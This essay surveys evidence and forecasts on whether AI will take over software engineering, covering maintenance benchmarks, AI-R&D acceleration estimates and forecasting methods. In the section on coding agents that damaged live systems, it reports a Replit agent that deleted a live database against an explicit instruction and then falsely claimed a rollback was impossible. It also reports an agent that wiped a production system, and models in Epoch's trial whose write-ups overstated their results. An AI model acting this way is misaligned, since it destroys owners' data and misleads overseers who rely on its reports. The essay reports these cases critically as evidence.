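Maintenance adds a difficulty that isolated tasks lack, because each change builds on earlier ones. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 20 programming problems divided into 93 checkpoints. Each checkpoint adds new requirements, and the agent has to extend its own earlier code to meet them. None of the 11 models tested completed any problem from start to finish, and the best passed 17.2% of the checkpoints.

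The code also got worse as it grew. In 80% of the runs, the program's complexity became more concentrated in a few tangled functions, and in about 90% the share of redundant or duplicated code rose. The same measures stayed roughly flat in the human-maintained projects that Orlanski and colleagues tracked for comparison. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but didn't stop the later decline.

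*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the history of real projects instead. Its 100 tasks cover an average of 233 days of development and 71 successive changes each, and the agent works through many rounds to bring the old code up to the later version's standard. Most models avoided regressions (changes that break something that used to work) in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, avoided them in more than half.

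Small risks add up quickly over a history of that length. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking something with each change would get through 71 changes without a breakage only 49% of the time. A team that catches and repairs each breakage immediately can tolerate that rate. Duplicated and tangled code is harder to deal with, because it passes today's tests and makes later changes riskier.

Both benchmarks tested models from early 2026 or before. Leading models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are probably well out of date. The decline in code quality may be harder to fix, because training that rewards an agent for passing tests doesn't reward it for writing code that is easy to change later, unless developers add that reward.

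Two of Epoch's experiments with games offer indirect evidence on whether agents can keep a long piece of work on course. Mantell and Stewart report that in *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which early choices limit later ones, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty within six months. At the highest difficulty of the original game, the best model wins 20% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Long sequences of dependent decisions are therefore not a barrier in themselves, at least where the rules are fixed and the outcome is clear.

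The other experiment is less encouraging for maintenance. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly to see whether they would improve with practice, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence they did. An engineer who has looked after the payment service for five years remembers which changes caused trouble. An agent can consult its own notes and the code's recorded history, but the board-game result is a reason to doubt that agents can use such records well yet.

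### Finding the cause of a live failure

When a running system fails, engineers have to diagnose the fault from logs, measurements and records of requests passing between parts of the system. Most of this evidence is unrelated to the problem. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this, using 335 failures from three large business systems and more than 68 gigabytes of such records. The model has to work out when the failure began, which component caused it and why.

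The best model in the original OpenRCA paper, Claude 3.5, solved 11.3% of the cases. Anthropic reported about a third for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is fast progress, and today's models would probably do better. But OpenRCA tests diagnosis using only recorded data. The agent can't make the failure worse by trying something, and it doesn't have to choose between charging customers twice and losing a night's sales.

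People already have trouble repairing software under time pressure. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reported in November 2026 that bank executives and the US National Security Agency had told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. This shows that finding a flaw can be much quicker than changing a live system safely, and an AI in charge of maintenance would have to do both. It isn't evidence that coding agents wrote bad fixes.

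### How often people still step in

*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports Google DeepMind's own figures as of September 2026, which show how a company with some of the best models uses them daily. AI completed 91.3% of code changes inside the company, but only 11.9% of merge requests (another name for pull requests) counted as fully autonomous, meaning people had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people still set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote central parts themselves.

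If the two figures cover roughly the same changes, only about 13% of the AI's changes were autonomous even in this loose sense. The definition could understate or overstate the AI's autonomy. A change that took three one-line messages falls among the 88.1%, although the AI did nearly all the work. A change in the autonomous group may still have needed a person's approval before release, because the definition counts instructions but not approvals. Such a change would be on the second rung of the ladder of delegation rather than the third.

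The 88.1% also doesn't measure what AI is unable to do. Some engineers may steer a model because the result would otherwise be bad, and others because company policy calls for it or out of habit. To tell these cases apart, DeepMind would have to let the AI finish a random sample of changes alone and have reviewers compare the results with the steered ones.

Other developers' published figures mostly measure how much of the code AI writes. Huxiu puts the share at 80 to 90% for Anthropic and OpenAI, and a headline carried by Linford (2026), in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*, reports Anthropic as saying that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's new code. These figures are comparable with DeepMind's 91.3% but not with its 11.9%. A reader who knew only the authorship figures would badly overestimate how much of the work runs without people.

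Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that humans remained involved and the process as a whole had not sped up significantly. A month later, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in designing, training and debugging its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts give different impressions of how much AI is speeding up the work, but both describe it as assisting human researchers.

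### Coding agents that damaged live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

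In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, lost a live database while using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He had left a file on an old computer that recorded which parts of the cloud system already existed, and without it the agent created duplicates. Grigorev then supplied the file. While removing the duplicates, the agent ran a command that deleted the live system, including two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon's support staff recovered the data in about a day, and Grigorev took back control of destructive commands.

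Grigorev's agent was wrong about which system was live, and Lemkin's acted against an explicit instruction. Neither failed for lack of programming skill. In both cases the owner or the platform had given the agent the ability to delete live data, which its task didn't require. Engineers delete databases by accident too, and these cases don't show whether agents do it more often, because we don't know how many times agents have changed live systems safely. They do show that a company can't rely on an instruction as a safeguard when the agent is still able to ignore it.

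### The evidence for each stage

The last column rates how much weight the evidence can bear, whichever way it points.

| Stage | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the work and setting requirements | Models fell short on open-ended tasks in METR's November tests and Epoch's trials | Weak to moderate: consistent results, but few tasks and mostly research work |
| Writing a change that passes tests | High scores on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified | Strong for well-described tasks, despite the benchmark's faults |
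| Writing a change that a maintainer would merge | Maintainers sent back many passing changes; Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 | Moderate: real projects, but one issue at a time and no chance to revise |
| Approving and releasing changes | StrongDM's account of releasing code that nobody reads; DeepMind's 11.9% of changes with little instruction | Weak: one team's own account, and a figure that doesn't count approvals |
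| Diagnosing and repairing live failures | About a third of cases solved on OpenRCA in early 2026; the Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions | Weak: recorded failures, older models and individual incidents |
| Changing one program over years | Falling code quality in *SlopCodeBench*; frequent regressions in *SWE-CI* | Moderate for models of early 2026, weak for current ones |
| Retiring the software | None of these tests covers it | None |

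## When do forecasters expect full automation of software engineering?

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, and they moved much earlier during 2026. In August, its three forecasters each gave a date by which they thought a leading AI company had a 50% chance of automating its coding, and the dates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. In November, all the contributors to the group's next update expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers, a harder milestone, sometime in 2027. Both forecasts concern a single leading company and assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

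### Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher

The August forecasts in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) are for the Automated Coder. This milestone is reached when the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would rather do its coding using AI without engineers than engineers without AI. The company could reach it and still keep every engineer, because people and AI together may do better than either alone.

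The November forecasts are for the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as the point where the company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Researchers decide which experiments are worth running and also write the code for them.

Older forecasts used a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a "superhuman coder" had to do a company's coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Like the Automated Coder, this milestone was mainly about writing software, and it didn't require coming up with ideas or setting priorities.

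### Dates from time horizons and revenue

The AI Futures Project's original method extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the length of task an Automated Coder would have to handle. Nobody knows that length. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

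A horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, is 1,900 times the 63-minute horizon that METR gave Opus 4.6 in February. Reaching it takes 10.9 doublings, which would last until autumn 2029 at Kokotajlo's rate of one every four months. A three-year horizon would take only about six months longer. Kokotajlo's median at the time was mid-2028, more than a year earlier than steady doubling implies, so the forecast presumably relied heavily on the doublings speeding up. In August, Lifland and colleagues called disagreement over that speed-up a huge weakness of the method, along with doubt about whether any finite horizon is enough.

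A second method extrapolates from revenue. The forecasters found that AI company revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. They extend this curve for the leading developer and guess how much it would be earning when it had just built an Automated Coder. The curve doesn't account for profit margins or how much computing power the company sets aside for customers, which also affect revenue.

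Growth in the industry's total revenue can also mislead. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate so far in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth has sped up. A change in which company leads could distort the AI Futures Project's curve in the same way.

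### The uplift calculation

The group's preferred method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track the extra speed, which is uplift minus one, and assume that it grows exponentially:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, t is the time from now in months, and d is the number of months in which the extra speed doubles. If an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, it arrives after

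t = d · log₂( (U − 1) / (u₀ − 1) )

Kokotajlo's median values in August were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. The extra speed, meaning the uplift minus one, has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

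| Value changed | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |

The forecast date depends most on the starting speed-up, especially when that speed-up is close to 1x. Starting at 4% rather than 20% changes the date by a year, and a study could easily fail to distinguish the two.

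The final value of 20x is uncertain because uplift measures how productive engineers are with AI, while the milestone depends on what AI can do without them. Suppose AI did everything on the payment service except one decision a month that only a person could make. The engineers would work far faster, but the company would still need them. The AI Futures Project's full model puts the required uplift at 32x in its median case. The forecasters chose a lower value because that model doesn't account for the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people.

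### How much AI speeds up engineers

METR's first experiment on this question was a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects with and without the AI tools of early 2025 (METR, 2025). Their tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84x, for which the formula gives no date. The developers nevertheless believed that AI was making them faster, which is a reason for caution about every survey that asks engineers how much AI helps them.

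METR's newer data, published in February 2026, showed an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to join a study that would sometimes bar them from using it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

Anthropic's staff give far higher estimates, with a geometric mean of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026. METR (2026) had serious objections to an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, including the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between the surveys and the trials. It is also informed by a private estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the figure for research work as a whole at 1.7x.

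The forecasters also used the surveys to estimate the doubling time. Anthropic's figures rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the extra speed grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second figure, was well above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

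They argue correctly that staff who always exaggerate by the same proportion would still report the right growth rate, but the two surveys used different methods. The first figure is a median among 30 staff chosen for being the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean. The change of method could explain some of the apparent growth, though only a large effect could explain a twelvefold rise in the extra speed.

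Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up coding would cover only part of an engineer's work. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer uplift from Anthropic's code output. The discussion of that estimate includes the point that if half of the job isn't coding and AI can't speed that half up, infinitely fast coding only doubles the output.

### The forecasters' dates in August

Each forecaster combined the three methods and then adjusted the result by judgement.

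| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo made the smallest adjustment. The three methods had given nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods share one model of how capabilities grow. The AI Futures Project says its forecasters may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before choosing his values.

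Lifland moved his date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same with the group's previous model, guessing 2030 when it put the superhuman coder in December 2028, and he now thinks his guess was better. He also suspects that a shortage of good training data will slow progress more than the model assumes.

Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident, so he lowered the probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by 2035. One of his reasons was that AI's technical skill might grow faster than its ability to reason soundly and do what people intend, in which case uplift would stall even as models became better programmers. GPT-6 Astra showed this sort of weakness in Epoch AI's trial when it misread its own failed runs.

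### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an estimate that changed these forecasts. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

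METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

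Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Only the first explanation would weaken the finding, and there isn't enough public data to tell which is right.

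*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Progress has sped up before because developers found a better way to build models, without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of capability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

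Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. This included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, since METR saw the unpublished evidence and had no obvious motive to exaggerate. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

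Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires roughly a doubling of progress that AI could plausibly have caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already passed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that those models posed low catastrophic risk.

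### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues translated METR's estimate into a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, which brings the normal rate of 1 up to 1.7. In August, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three.

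AI would have to multiply research labour by much more than two to double the pace of AI progress, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI capability grows through more computing power for training and through better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by computing power. With no extra computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

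Researchers moving at that speed also use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates an uplift of about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x. Under the August formula, a starting uplift of 10x in November 2026 would lead to the Automated Coder in about five months. This comparison is rough because Cotra's figure covers all research labour, while the formula covers coding.

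Other people make different estimates of how much extra labour speeds up progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that a labour uplift of about 5x would double the pace of progress, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8x. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. If it was observing 4x, doubling would take about 40x, and an uplift of 12x would fall well short. Either Anthropic's estimate was badly wrong, as Greenblatt believed, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

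The November update then uses six methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extending research taste in a straight line | The recent pace continues but doesn't increase | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff-reported labour uplift | The reports are accurate and growth is exponential | Mid-2028 |
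| Extending the automated share of Anthropic's research tasks | The trend in the company's own chart continues | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per point on the Epoch index | Each point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered for a 1.7x acceleration | The model is right about what follows | February 2027 |

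The last method keeps only the simulated futures in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026, which were a small minority in Kokotajlo's version. In those futures, AI usually has better research taste by September 2026 than the straight-line method assumes. In the median case, it matches a median human researcher. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May, which implies slower growth, the date moved later. It is hard to put much trust in the February 2027 date, because a model that gave the observed result less than a 4% chance is probably wrong somewhere. The forecasters looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

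They could also have treated METR's figure more sceptically. If the all-developer estimate of 1.4 is closer to the truth, and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, the acceleration due to AI is about 1.3x. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year. That would put the new evidence at the top of a sceptic's range rather than far outside it. The straight-line method deserves more weight than the filtered model because it depends only on the recent pace continuing, though that pace comes from the same assessment.

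The update's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's report was their biggest reason.

### Evidence for later dates

Epoch AI published the most direct contrary evidence a month earlier, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but didn't fully solve the task either.

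Epoch AI's result doesn't contradict METR, because AI could double a company's pace by running experiments, fixing code and analysing results while people supply the best ideas. But a Superhuman AI Researcher has to supply the ideas too, and the result suggests that models were still far from doing that this autumn. The test covered only one invention and a few models, and the newest systems may have narrowed the gap since. Anyone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 should expect models to pass tests like this one soon.

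In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its research as a whole, even though AI was completing most of its code changes. This is also a reason for doubt, although Anthropic may simply be ahead.

METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which AI is exceptionally good at. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks at around 20 times that on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. Together, these figures imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the easiest-to-check tasks than on the work AI companies actually do. An index built mostly from checkable tasks could therefore start rising twice as fast without a comparable change in ordinary engineering.

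*When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) describes a July 2025 workshop where observers disagreed about what AI's growing part in research meant. Some took it as a sign that full automation was coming, and others regarded it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. METR's assessment makes the second view harder to hold about Anthropic, but it doesn't show that AI will take over the last and hardest-to-check parts of the job on the same schedule.

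### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the date matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published.

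*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to 75%, and by August their range was 70 to 90%. The scenario reaches the automation of coding 21 months after its April 2025 publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until early 2028.

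The predictions in *AI 2027* varied widely in accuracy. It expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. It expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Research uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, was well behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Nine months later, the same group judged the acceleration due to AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that swing must reflect the difficulty of measuring uplift.

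The forecasters' own dates have swung too. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029, but moved to mid-2028 in April 2026 and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. Their willingness to publish every change is admirable and unusual, but a company shouldn't plan to the nearest quarter around a date that moves by two years within nine months.

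Company leaders have tended to predict automation too early. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic reported that AI was writing more than 80% of its code in mid-2026 and over 90% later that year, so the first part of his prediction came true at his own company roughly a year late. Amodei's prediction was only about who writes the code, and Anthropic's official expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is bolder. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rated it about 6% likely.

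In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that by 2030 progress might slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research. They gave none of these a probability in their summary, so no outcome could prove them wrong. They also wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer half an hour, but this was soon out of date. Within weeks, METR had put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about an hour.

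Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

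These misses are good evidence against assuming that progress will disappoint. They are weaker evidence about when an Automated Coder will arrive, because that milestone is harder to measure than revenue or mathematics scores. *AI 2027* overestimated how quickly AI would change engineers' work in the forecast's first year, and may now be underestimating it.

### Why other organisations will have later dates

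Both milestones depend on what the leading AI company would prefer, and that company is about the most favourable place for AI to take over software engineering. It can use its best models before anyone else. For example, Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview about six weeks before its announcement in April. It can also use far more computing power on each problem than its customers can, and its engineers know better than anyone how to use the models.

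The gap was already visible in early 2026. METR's February data on developers showed an uplift of at most 1.2x, while Anthropic's staff reported 4x in April. Different methods explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it. The formula gives September 2027 for an organisation that starts at 4x and May 2029 for one that starts at 1.2x, even if both then improve at the same rate.

A bank that had to choose between its engineers and its AI might well keep the engineers, even years after an AI company with the same model available had chosen the AI. Some of the bank's engineers may be the only people who know why a payment system from the 1990s rounds certain amounts the way it does, and which other systems rely on it. The rules for financial firms also require independent approval of changes, and a more capable model doesn't remove that requirement.

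A hospital has similar old systems but can't learn by letting them fail, since patients may be harmed before anyone reverses the change. The AI must also work with equipment and records that differ between hospitals, and it may have learned little about them in training. By contrast, an open-source project's code is public and models have learned it well, but volunteers often maintain it with no budget for running agents and little time to check what other people's agents send them.

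Adoption of AI is uneven even for simple uses. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The AI Futures Project's dates are closer to the earliest point at which it could make sense for any company to prefer losing its engineers to losing its AI. The project doesn't forecast when an ordinary company would make that choice.

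## What are the strongest reasons to expect people to stay in charge of software?

Most people who doubt that AI will take over software accept that it can write code but have doubts about the rest of the job. Some think that deciding what to build is the hard part, or that a program depends on an understanding only its makers have. Others point out that AI learns best from work a computer can check, or expect institutions to keep people in control whatever AI can do. The first three arguments are reasons AI might be unable to do the work, and the last is a reason people might not let it.

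### Deciding what to build

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as slow machines and awkward programming languages, while essential difficulties belong to the software itself. In the payment service, remembering the exact command that stores a payment number is an accidental difficulty. Deciding what counts as the same payment is an essential one, and a better programming language wouldn't make it easier.

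Brooks traced the essential difficulty to four properties of software. It is complex, because hardly any two parts are alike. It has to conform to other systems and institutions, whose rules are often arbitrary. People keep changing what they want from it, and no single diagram can show how it works. Conformity is a particular problem for anyone who hopes to work out a design by reasoning alone, because a card network's rules, for example, are whatever somebody chose to write.

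Brooks reasoned that if accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total and a new tool eliminates it, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times as fast. A tenfold gain therefore requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. He doubted the share was that large, and concluded that no single development, AI included, would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

Recent figures fit this reasoning. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) cite earlier studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If coding became instant, those developers would work only 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast. The article also cites a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. If eight times the lines means coding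 became eight times faster, then coding was about 26% of the work beforehand, and making it instant would raise the gain only from 30% to 36%. Lines are a poor measure of speed, because an agent may write more of them for the same feature, but most of the remaining work is clearly not coding.

The arithmetic shows that doing the accidental work isn't enough, but it leaves open whether AI can do the essential work. Brooks ruled out AI based on the AI of the 1980s, mainly speech recognition and systems of hand-written rules. He thought computers could generate programs from a description of the problem only in tidy fields such as sorting. He could hardly imagine this spreading to ordinary software, but it has. The programmer Paul Dix, quoted by Willison (2026), describes a million lines of code that AI wrote and then refined over a couple of months, and that now run on millions of developers'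 machines. But the AI had an existing program to compare its own against. The case doesn't refute Brooks's main point, because people had already decided what the software should do.

A better reply comes from Brooks himself, who thought clients could never specify a modern program correctly until they had tried some versions of it, and who recommended building quick prototypes. AI makes prototypes very cheap. The shop could try three rules for spotting duplicate payments, each on a small share of customers, and compare the complaints. An agent could then do much of the essential work by trial and error. Somebody would still have to say how many wrongly refused coffee purchases are as bad as one double charge, but the owner might need to say so only once.

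Brooks argues only that faster coding won't be enough. Some programmers go further and argue that AI can't make the necessary decisions. David Abram, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that models don't know why a decision is right and "don't choose". To refute him, an AI would have to use a shop's complaints, sales and support messages to choose a year's worth of software changes. The owners would then have to prefer its choices to their product managers' without knowing who made which. Today's models would probably fail, given their results on METR's judgement tasks and in Epoch's trial on its own staff's work.

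### Programs that depend on their makers' understanding

Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of knowing how to do something well and also being able to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of a shop's payment service knows which part of the business each piece of code handles, why it is written that way, and where a new feature belongs. Finding the right place means noticing that the feature resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than the resemblance between two faces.

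His main evidence was a compiler that one team had written and a second team wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language. The second team had the code, full documentation and the first team's personal advice, but in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure. The first team spotted these at once and suggested solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

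Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if it keeps running. He called it "strictly impossible" to revive such a program from its documentation alone, and recommended that a new team throw the code away and start again.

A coding agent usually starts each session in the same position as that new team. The programmer Dave (2025) argues in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"* that language models have no theory in Naur's sense and so can't do a programmer's work. The code that agents wrote in *SlopCodeBench* decayed much as the compiler did, which Naur would have predicted.

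But the programmers who ruined the compiler were human, and many companies depend on programs whose developers left years ago. It is often fairer to compare an agent with a new employee reading the same old code than with the original team.

An agent can also reread the whole codebase and its recorded history before each change, which few employees would do. Naur's compiler story is weaker evidence than he thought that written records aren't enough. By his own account, the documentation discussed at length the features that the second team failed to use, so the team had much of the knowledge on paper but missed it or didn't see that it applied. A more thorough reader might have done better.

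There is some evidence that agents do form theories. Sean Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, accepts Naur's account of programming but points out that agents' logs are full of guesses about how a system works, tests of those guesses, and revisions. Agents sometimes find the cause of a fault before he does. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) used simple statistical probes to read an agent's internal state as it edited a real codebase. The probes recovered properties of the code, such as whether it was correct, for both the current program and versions the agent had not yet written. They didn't test for knowledge of the part of the world the code serves, which Naur's theory also covers.

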